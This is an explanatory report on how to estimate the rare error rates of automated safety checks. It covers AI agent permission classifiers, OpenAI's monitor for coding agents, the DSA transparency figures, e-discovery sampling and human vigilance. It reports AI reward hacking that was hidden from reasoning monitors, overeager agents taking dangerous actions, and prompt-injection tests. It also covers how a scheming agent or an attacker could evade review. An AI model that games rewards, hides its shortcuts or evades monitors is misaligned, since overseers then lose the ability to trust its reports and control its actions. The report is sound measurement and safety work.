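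OpenAI's headline figure for Auto-review is a 99.1% approval rate on real requests to go beyond the sandbox. Users had already approved these requests, so the figure measures how often Auto-review agreed with them. Trębacz and colleagues say that one problem with manual approval is that users approve commands without fully understanding them. Auto-review may therefore have been right to deny some of the 0.9%, and it may have made the same mistakes as users in approving some of the 99.1%.

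The reported "effective approval rate" of 99.93% covers all actions, most of which stayed inside the sandbox, where the reviewer agent never saw them. The figure measures how rarely Auto-review blocks an action, and it would be even higher if the reviewer agent approved everything.

For harmful actions, OpenAI relied on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 99.3% of the synthetic prompt injections, in which planted text tries to hijack the agent. These covered three categories of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside server. When Trębacz and colleagues include all categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate drops to 90.2%, which leaves a miss rate of 9.8%. They add that Auto-review allowed the additional misses mostly because it rated them as not serious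 enough to deny, and that they often agreed. If so, some of the reference labels were too strict and 9.8% overstates the problem. A reader who saw only one of the two figures would get a very different impression of Auto-review depending on which one it was.

The 9.7% and 17% figures can't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's at stopping overeager agents, because OpenAI's researchers constructed their cases and Anthropic collected its cases from real work. Nobody has published a test of both systems on the same actions.

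### What does it mean when a monitor finds nothing?

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding sessions reads each whole session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that about 1,000 sessions out of tens of millions triggered alerts of moderate severity in the monitor's first five months. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an AI system deliberately pursues a hidden goal.

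Many of the 1,000 alerts came from tests in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoked the agents, so the total is not a count of misbehaviour in ordinary work. The zero at the highest level is harder to interpret, because it could mean that no agent did anything that belonged there or that the monitor failed to recognise it.

Suppose ten such sessions occurred and the monitor catches or misses each one independently. If it has a 50% chance of catching each one, the probability of no alerts is 0.5¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. If it has a 1% chance, the probability is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. Zero alerts are therefore strong evidence of good behaviour if the monitor is good at catching scheming, and almost no evidence if it isn't.

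Some evidence suggests that the monitor works. It flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and it found incidents that would probably have gone unnoticed. The monitor also made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. But employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sabotage test was in several respects easier than real use. A scheming agent would presumably also try to make its sessions look ordinary. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses incidents in open-ended real traffic, so the count of zero doesn't establish whether serious cases occurred.

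Less than 0.1% of internal traffic remains outside the monitor, mainly from custom or local set-ups. That percentage is very small, but 0.1% of ten million sessions would be 10,000. Unusual behaviour may also be more likely in unusual set-ups.

### When the figure improves and the behaviour doesn't

Google published an example in October 2026, along with its model Gemini 4 Argon. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task through a shortcut, such as passing an automatic check without doing the work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the part of Google's safety report on what happens when training acts directly on that text. Google estimated the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

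The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the first figure would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

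As a rough illustration, if the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks that the model's text did not mention would have quadrupled from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, or by only about a tenth. The count of hacking-related terms dropped much further, possibly because the model's discussions of its hacks became shorter or used other words.

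The likely explanation is that pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach it either to take fewer shortcuts or to write less about them. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, which is meant to keep the reasoning informative. Google could detect the problem in this run because it had examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

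Approval statistics can improve in the same misleading way without any training. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", and a Python command can do almost anything. These commands run outside the sandbox without review. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards switched off. Each such rule reduces the number of approval requests, and probably of denials, so the figures on a dashboard that tracks friction would improve while some of the riskiest commands were no longer counted.

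An administrator who wants to know whether fewer denials are good news should check whether more actions are skipping review. The log of permission decisions may not be enough for this. Claude Code's log, for example, lists the same source for approval by an allow rule and automatic approval by the classifier.

### What must platforms publish about their errors?

Unlike the laws on human review, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, requires companies to publish error figures. According to the European Commission, providers must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated content moderation, along with figures such as the number of items they took down. They must also describe what they use automation for and which safeguards they apply.

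A common format now makes the reports easier to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates, including a section on automated moderation and indicators of accuracy. Providers had to start collecting data in this format on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due in late February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), very large platforms and search engines have to report twice a year and other services at least once a year.

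These figures can be misread in the same ways as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a platform that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. If a platform calculates its error rate from the posts it removed, harmful posts that stayed up don't count as errors. A reader can't learn much from the percentage without knowing which cases the platform checked and who judged them.

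Agence Europe reports Commission data from February 2026, according to which users had contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms had overturned 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. No one could have learned the scale of the problem from individual appeals. But the 30% figure does not give the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a good case, while others with an equally good case may not bother.

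Who decides the appeal also matters. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions, so an internal appeal usually compares the first decision with the platform's second reading of its own rules. Users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The higher share could mean that outsiders judge more strictly, or that only people with strong cases go that far.

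Anthropic's ban figures leave a similar gap. The company overturned 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, which is 10.6% of the appeals but only about 0.4% of the bans. That second figure would be the error rate if nobody else was wrongly banned. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The published totals are compatible with both, and they don't cover accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

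Anthropic also doesn't divide the bans by reason, although the possible grounds range from dangerous use to living in a country where it doesn't offer its services. It does break down its reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. Of 15,079 reports in the same six months, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. The two methods are likely to fail in different ways, so an overseer can learn more from these numbers than from the total.

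Anthropic also files a report under the DSA. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of its chatbot service, Claude.ai, to which the Act applies. The company says the reporting templates are "not always suitable" for this kind of service. Neither this report nor the ban statistics cover permission decisions in Claude Code, so Anthropic itself chooses which error rates to publish for them.

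## How many decisions must be checked to find rare errors?

An administrator can estimate an unpublished miss rate by judging a random sample of passed cases. This works well for common errors, but rarer errors require checking more cases.

If a share *p* of the cases are errors, a random draw is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

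chance that the sample contains at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this chance to 95% and solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Errors among the cases | Chance that 1,000 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
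| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

In the invented example of a million actions, 17 of the 995,917 that passed are harmful. An administrator who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 17 has to check about 161,000 passed actions. This is a little less than 3/*p* because the sample is a sizable part of the log. At one minute each, the checks would take about 2,700 hours.

The formula assumes that the person checking recognises every error. If they recognise only half, the effective *p* halves and the number of checks needed doubles. The formula also assumes independent draws. Reading 60 whole sessions of 50 commands each is easier than reading 3,000 scattered commands, but commands from one session resemble each other. If *m* is the number of commands per session and *r* the correlation between them, 3,000 commands are equivalent to about 3,000 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent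 checks. Even with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 500.

### When a sample contains no errors

Suppose the administrator checks 3,000 passed cases and finds nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, and the same formula shows how far above. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996.

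For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 1,000, so a million passed cases could still include up to 1,000 harmful ones. The administrator can honestly report "no errors found in 3,000 checks", but many readers would take that to mean far fewer than 1,000 harmful cases.

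### Nine misses in 52 cases

When a sample does contain errors, the confidence interval has both a lower and an upper end. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in real sessions, which means it missed nine. The 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 8% to about 30%. At the lower rate, nine or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

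So the 17% figure is compatible with a classifier that misses anywhere from one overeager action in twelve to almost one in three. OpenAI's 9.7% for its own reviewer lies inside this range. Even if the two companies had used comparable cases, 52 cases would be too few to show which system was better.

Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label the attempt. The company plans to expand the set. Narrowing the interval to about four percentage points on either side would take roughly 340 cases.

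### The elusion test

Lawyers have faced the same problem for years. In a large US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and may have to find them among millions. Keyword searches or trained software do much of the sorting. The documents not selected are called the null set. Lawyers read a random sample of the null set to estimate elusion, the share of it that is actually relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes elusion as the "error rate of the discard pile".

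For an automated safety decision, the null set corresponds to the passed cases, and elusion is the share of them that are harmful. Elusion can be tiny even when the false-negative rate is high, because the passed cases include so many harmless ones.

The test is popular partly because the alternative takes so much work. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains in *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* that when relevant documents are very rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be huge to give a useful estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents that the process found.

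In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether to make the drug company Mallinckrodt sample the documents that its keyword search hadn't found. The City of Rockford and others, who had sued Mallinckrodt over the price of the drug Acthar, wanted a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. Mallinckrodt objected to the cost.

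The court sided with the plaintiffs. Under federal rules, a lawyer must certify, after reasonable inquiry, that a disclosure is complete, and the court considered sampling the null set a reasonable way to support that certification. It also found the burden proportionate, since the stakes were large and Mallinckrodt had offered no evidence of what the sample would cost. But it stressed that nobody expects a perfect production.

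Estimating elusion, the share of the null set that is relevant, to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, however large the null set is. In a null set of a million documents, 2 percentage points is 20,000 documents. That margin is calculated for the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, and it is narrower when errors are rare. If a sample of 2,400 contains no relevant documents, the rule of three puts elusion below about 0.125%, or 1,250 documents in a million.

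### From two errors to a catch rate

Now suppose a platform's classifier has passed 1,000,000 cases. Reviewers check a random 3,000 and find 2 harmful ones. Scaling up gives

1,000,000 × 2 / 3,000 ≈ 670 missed cases.

The 95% interval for missed harmful cases runs from roughly 80 to 2,400. If the classifier also caught 900 harmful cases, its catch rate is 900 / (900 + missed), and the best estimate is 57%. The rate would be about 92% with 80 misses and about 27% with 2,400, and the platform's 3,000 careful judgements are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

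The interval is this wide because the estimate is based on only two errors. If a sample contains *k* errors, chance typically moves the estimate by about 1/√*k* of its value, which is 71% for two errors and 10% for a hundred. At this error rate, finding a hundred errors would take about 150,000 checks.

The calculation also assumes that all 900 catches are correct and that every missed case is among those that passed. Both assumptions often fail in legal review, where people as well as software sort the documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software left four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 76%. But samples of the other two groups show that a tenth of the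 documents marked relevant are not, and that reviewers wrongly rejected about 300,000, so actual recall is 37%.

Real reviews show similar gaps. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared an AI review with a conventional one, in which software ranked documents for a 24-person team. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that both covered the same 45,004 documents, and that the AI found 88% of the relevant ones while the team found 64%. According to ACEDS, an elusion sample, which checks the documents the software discarded, had put the conventional review's recall at 100%. The discarded documents were clean because the relevant ones the review missed were documents that people had read and rejected.

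Some courts now refuse to accept elusion samples alone. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a ruling in litigation over insulin prices. The defendant, Express Scripts, wanted to exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its validation sample. The judge found that this could make the recall figure unreliable and ordered sampling from the full set. ACEDS reports a similar order in a case against Uber. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs in both cases. He therefore has an interest in stricter checks, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

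A coding agent's actions also fall into several groups, since many of them never reach the classifier. A sample of only the classifier's approvals might contain no harmful commands even though some ran under the allow rules.

The insulin court also accepted a recall target of 70% or higher as reasonable at that stage. That may be fine for documents, since a missed email often matters little if a dozen others contain the same information. But if the classifier fails to stop the deletion of a production database, that deletion does harm regardless of how many others the classifier stopped.

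### Checking where errors are likely

Reviewers can get more out of the same number of checks by concentrating on suspicious cases. In stratified sampling, they divide the cases into groups, sample each group at its own rate, and then scale each result back up to the group's true size:

estimated errors = sum over groups of (cases in the group × errors found / cases checked).

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used this method to check an AI model's labels. The goal was to estimate what share of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language has a matching built-in control. The model sorted 4,661 passages from 481 instruction files into three groups: not about security, about security without a matching control, and about security with one. Two security practitioners then judged 60 passages from each group without seeing the model's labels. After reweighting,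 an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, with an interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. A simple random sample of 180 passages would probably have contained very few such rules.

For passed cases, the groups could come from a risk score. Suppose 500 of the 670 missed cases are among the 10,000 with the highest risk scores, and the other 170 are among the remaining 990,000. Reviewers check 1,500 cases from each group. In the high-risk group they should find about 75 errors, from which they would estimate a total of between roughly 400 and 620. In the other group they will most likely find none, and by the rule of three it could still contain almost 2,000 errors.

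With score-weighted sampling, the plausible total number of errors is about 400 to 2,600, compared with 80 to 2,400 from the simple random sample. This raises the lower limit substantially but doesn't reduce the upper limit. Score-weighted sampling is therefore a good way to find errors, learn what they have in common and show that a problem is at least a certain size. It is much less useful for showing that few errors remain, unless reviewers also check many cases that look safe.

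The source of the severity score also matters. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, so a score from the classifier might well rank those cases high. But a harmful action that the classifier misclassified as routine would get a low score, and reviewers would rarely check it.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) go further and use the errors they find to choose where to sample. They point out that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about 10 million uniformly drawn samples. But the language models they tested failed much more often on some inputs than on others. On one school maths problem whose names and numbers could be changed, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

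Kim and colleagues' method starts with uniform sampling, then gradually draws more inputs like the ones that caused failures. To correct for this, it gives each failure less weight in proportion to how much it oversampled that input. In the best case, it matched uniform sampling's precision with 156 times fewer model runs. But the conditions were favourable. The inputs came from fixed templates, every question had a known answer, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. An administrator looking for harmful commands has no template, and may not have a first failure to start from.

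### Many machine labels, a few human ones

Instead of choosing which cases people read, an organisation can have an AI model grade all of them and use people to correct the total. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, does this in two steps. With 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one,

estimate = average machine label over all cases + average of (human label − machine label) over the cases people checked.

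If the people checked a random sample, the second term corrects the grader's bias on average, even when the grader is bad, but a bad grader makes the estimate noisier. For rare errors, chance typically moves the estimated number of misses by about *N*√(*d*/*n*), where *N* is the number of cases, *n* the number that people checked and *d* the share on which grader and human disagree. With only the human labels, that figure would be *N*√(*p*/*n*). So in this simple form the machine labels help only if disagreements are rarer than errors.

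That condition is hard to meet. Suppose that a million passed cases include 670 misses, and that a grader finds 500 of them but also raises 1,000 false alarms. It is right about 99.9% of the cases but wrong about 1,170. With 3,000 human checks, the estimated number of misses would typically be off by about 620 by chance, compared with 470 without the grader. A grader that found 600 misses and raised only 50 false alarms would reduce that error to 200.

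A 2024 refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the machine labels get. With the ideal weight, even the first grader would make 3,000 human checks as informative as about 4,000.

Epidemiologists have an older correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the grader flags a share *q* of all cases, catches a share *c* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the harmless ones, the true share of harmful cases is (*q* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*). When harm is rare, a small error in *a* can change the estimate a lot. With the first grader, *q* is 0.15% and *a* is 0.1%, which correctly gives 670 misses. Mismeasuring *a* as 0.12% would give about 400.

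*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work on both corrections. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also addresses how to get valid statistics from imperfect AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative based on constrained maximum likelihood.

None of these corrections improves the grader itself. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 AI judges and found that their verdicts rarely changed when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions. An organisation that changes its rules, for example to let agents delete shared branches, shouldn't expect the machine labels to change with them, so it needs new human labels made under the new rules.

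### Planting known errors

Seeded test cases avoid the problem of rarity because the organisation decides how many harmful cases to include. About 340 harmful cases are enough to measure a miss rate of 17% to within four percentage points, whether real harm occurs once in a hundred cases or once in a million.

Reviewers can also use seeded cases to estimate roughly how many real cases a classifier missed. If it catches 83 of 100 seeded cases, its catch rate is probably between 74% and 90%. If it caught 900 real harmful cases in the same period, it missed about 180 (900/0.83 − 900).

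Seeded cases give a valid estimate only if they are as hard to catch as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. The interval for the 52 real overeager actions starts at 8%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The two sets differ in both the kind of harm and the kind of evidence, and these figures don't show which matters more. Either way, the synthetic test, though larger and more precise, would have been a poor guide to the miss rate on real overeager actions.

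Reviewers can use a random sample to check the seeded cases. If the classifier really missed only 180 cases in a million, 3,000 random checks would contain two or more misses about 11% of the time. Finding two, as in the earlier example, would be weak evidence that the seeded cases were too easy.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Rare errors are harder to find in language models because the same request can produce a different answer each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

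Ten thousand answers per request is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it matched brute-force estimates using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But it needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually don't have, and it relies on an AI judge to recognise harm.

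The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 was estimated to answer harmfully about once in a million tries. For one innocent-looking paraphrase, the estimate was 19%. A precise estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests they have tested to the many more that users will send. They estimate each tested request's probability of producing the harmful output and look at the highest ones. They find that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the highest probability expected among *n* requests. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harm and the worst of 1,000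 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 100,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 50.

In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest-risk request came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. This is impressive for predicting something that hasn't happened yet, but a factor of ten is a lot when the forecast is used to decide whether a release is safe. Each forecast extends a line fitted to only ten points, and the tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation.

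*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours in models whose weights are secret by breaking one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts lead to long answers, a tenth of those to very long ones, and so on for four steps, the longest answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000, but each step only requires observing a 1-in-10 event. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. However, the method requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length or repetitiveness of an answer, and would be harder to apply to a command that either deletes the database or doesn't. The prompts are also artificial strings generated from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and say the results don't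 estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

OpenAI's approach stays closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and use an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use these counts to forecast how often each kind will occur, then check the forecasts against real traffic after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

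The forecast was much worse for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A confidence interval around 1.7 would not have revealed the problem, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

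### What more checks can't fix

Every calculation so far assumes that the sampled cases come from the same system as the cases the overseer cares about. Software can change too quickly for this to hold. If an administrator collects 30,000 clean checks over three months and the vendor updates the classifier each month, only 10,000 of those checks apply to the current version. The limit for that version is 3 in 10,000, three times the pooled figure. Rates also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this.

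Attackers may also adapt, since those who learn that reviewers concentrate on high-scoring cases have a reason to make their attacks score low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts don't cover adversaries who adjust their requests to the model. It helps to keep the selection secret and draw some cases completely at random, because nobody can then avoid the random sample by changing how a case looks.

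Random sampling includes kinds of error nobody has thought of, in proportion to how often they occur, but a reviewer with a checklist may not recognise them. If an agent leaks a file through five commands that each look harmless, a reviewer who judges single commands could check all five and approve them. Williams and colleagues address this with an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which they show would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind at about 0.003% of traffic, the same as the upper limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations.

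A review can also miss errors before sampling begins. A full reading of 50 of Yan's instruction files showed that the keyword search had found only 66.3% of their security rules. The 4.4% estimate applies only to the rules the search found, and reweighting cannot extend it to the rest.

Some errors are so harmful that one is too many. As Angell and colleagues point out, a model that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful answer a day on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, reviewers would need to check three million answers and find no harmful ones. Even that rate may be unacceptable if the harm is a wiped production database or usable instructions for a weapon, and the first error in the sample would be the disaster that the review was supposed to prevent. An organisation has to limit such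 harm by other means, such as backups, or credentials that don't allow the agent to delete the database.

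## How well do people notice errors that are rare?

Reviewers have to recognise the errors in a sample, however large it is. They tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, and the share they miss can also grow as a work shift goes on.

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps. They were asked to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about a dozen times every half-hour. They missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half-hour and one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

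A double jump was over so quickly that a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that X-rays of luggage, by contrast, stay on the screen until the viewer moves on, as a logged command does. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, also cite research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read real mammograms. But people miss rare targets even when they have unlimited time to look.

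### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. At 1%, each person searched 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when the base rate was 50%, and 30% when it was 1%. Researchers on visual search call the base rate "prevalence", and they call this the low-prevalence effect. When the same researchers later used X-ray images of luggage, the miss rate rose from 20% at a base rate of 50% to 46% at 2%.

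Kunar and colleagues describe a model in which people searching for rare targets give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they call an object a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the first effect with eye-tracking data, reporting that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer could therefore see many dubious commands in a month and still be bad at noticing a kind that appears once a year.

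### When is it rational to miss rare targets?

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well a person can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the person needs before saying "harmful".

In a simple model, each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, expressed as a number. These numbers follow a normal curve centred on 0 for harmless cases and on *d*′ for harmful cases, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer says "harmful" whenever the number is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (false positives) but increases misses. To reduce both, the reviewer needs a higher *d*′, which might come from training or better information.

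The best threshold depends on the base rate *b* and on the cost of each error. Suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Saying "harmless" has an expected cost equal to the probability that the case is harmful times the cost of a miss. Saying "harmful" has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is harmless times the cost of a false alarm. Comparing the two with Bayes' rule, the reviewer should say "harmful" when

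probability of this evidence if harmful ÷ probability of this evidence if harmless > *k*,

where *k* = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

On the scale of impressions, the best threshold is *d*′/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*′.

If half of all cases are harmful and both errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the best threshold for a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 is 1.0. If only 1% of cases are harmful, *k* is 99 and the best threshold is about 3.3. The table compares the two thresholds at the lower base rate, giving each false alarm a weight of 1.

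**Invented illustration: 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful**

| | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases missed | 16 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1,571 | 5 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | 1,587 | 95 |
| Total cost if a miss is 99 times as bad | about 3,140 | about 8,940 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer who misses 90 of the 100 harmful cases is doing the job well. This might apply to a filter for mildly annoying posts, where removing a post needlessly does as much harm as letting an annoying one through. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's threshold leads to nearly three times as much harm as the lower threshold would.

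At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a miss has to be about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify a threshold of 1.0. That ratio seems plausible for wiping a production database but not for deleting a stale branch. Reviewers get a sense of the base rate by doing the work, but they may learn how bad a miss is only after a disaster. Their threshold can therefore rise gradually even though nobody decided that misses had become more acceptable.

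### Mammograms and airport X-rays

Some of the best field evidence comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half showed visible cancer, and half came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The additions raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that an added scan was out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half of the scans they saw showed cancer.

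The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, so those 7 can't have been especially hard to see. The radiologists raised more false alarms in the laboratory, on 27% of the cancer-free scans compared with 20% in the clinic, though chance could explain that difference.

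The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the extra misses. Interruptions or time pressure might still explain some of them. Also, 15 misses among 50 cancers are compatible with a true miss rate from about 18% to 45%.

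Evans and colleagues think that caution about rare events is usually sensible, and a rough calculation suggests that the radiologists weren't extreme. If their impressions followed the normal curves above, their *k* was about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic. If the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm stayed the same, the change in base rate should have multiplied *k* by 99. In the clinic they behaved as if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Many patients would put the ratio higher, but the radiologists don't seem to have been indifferent to missed cancers. The same calculation gives a lower sensitivity in the clinic, about 1.4 instead of 1.8, so a higher threshold may not fully explain the difference between the two settings.

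Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested recently trained screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, and these threats were rare in every set except the fourth. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, when threats were rare again.

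### Feedback can make the effect worse

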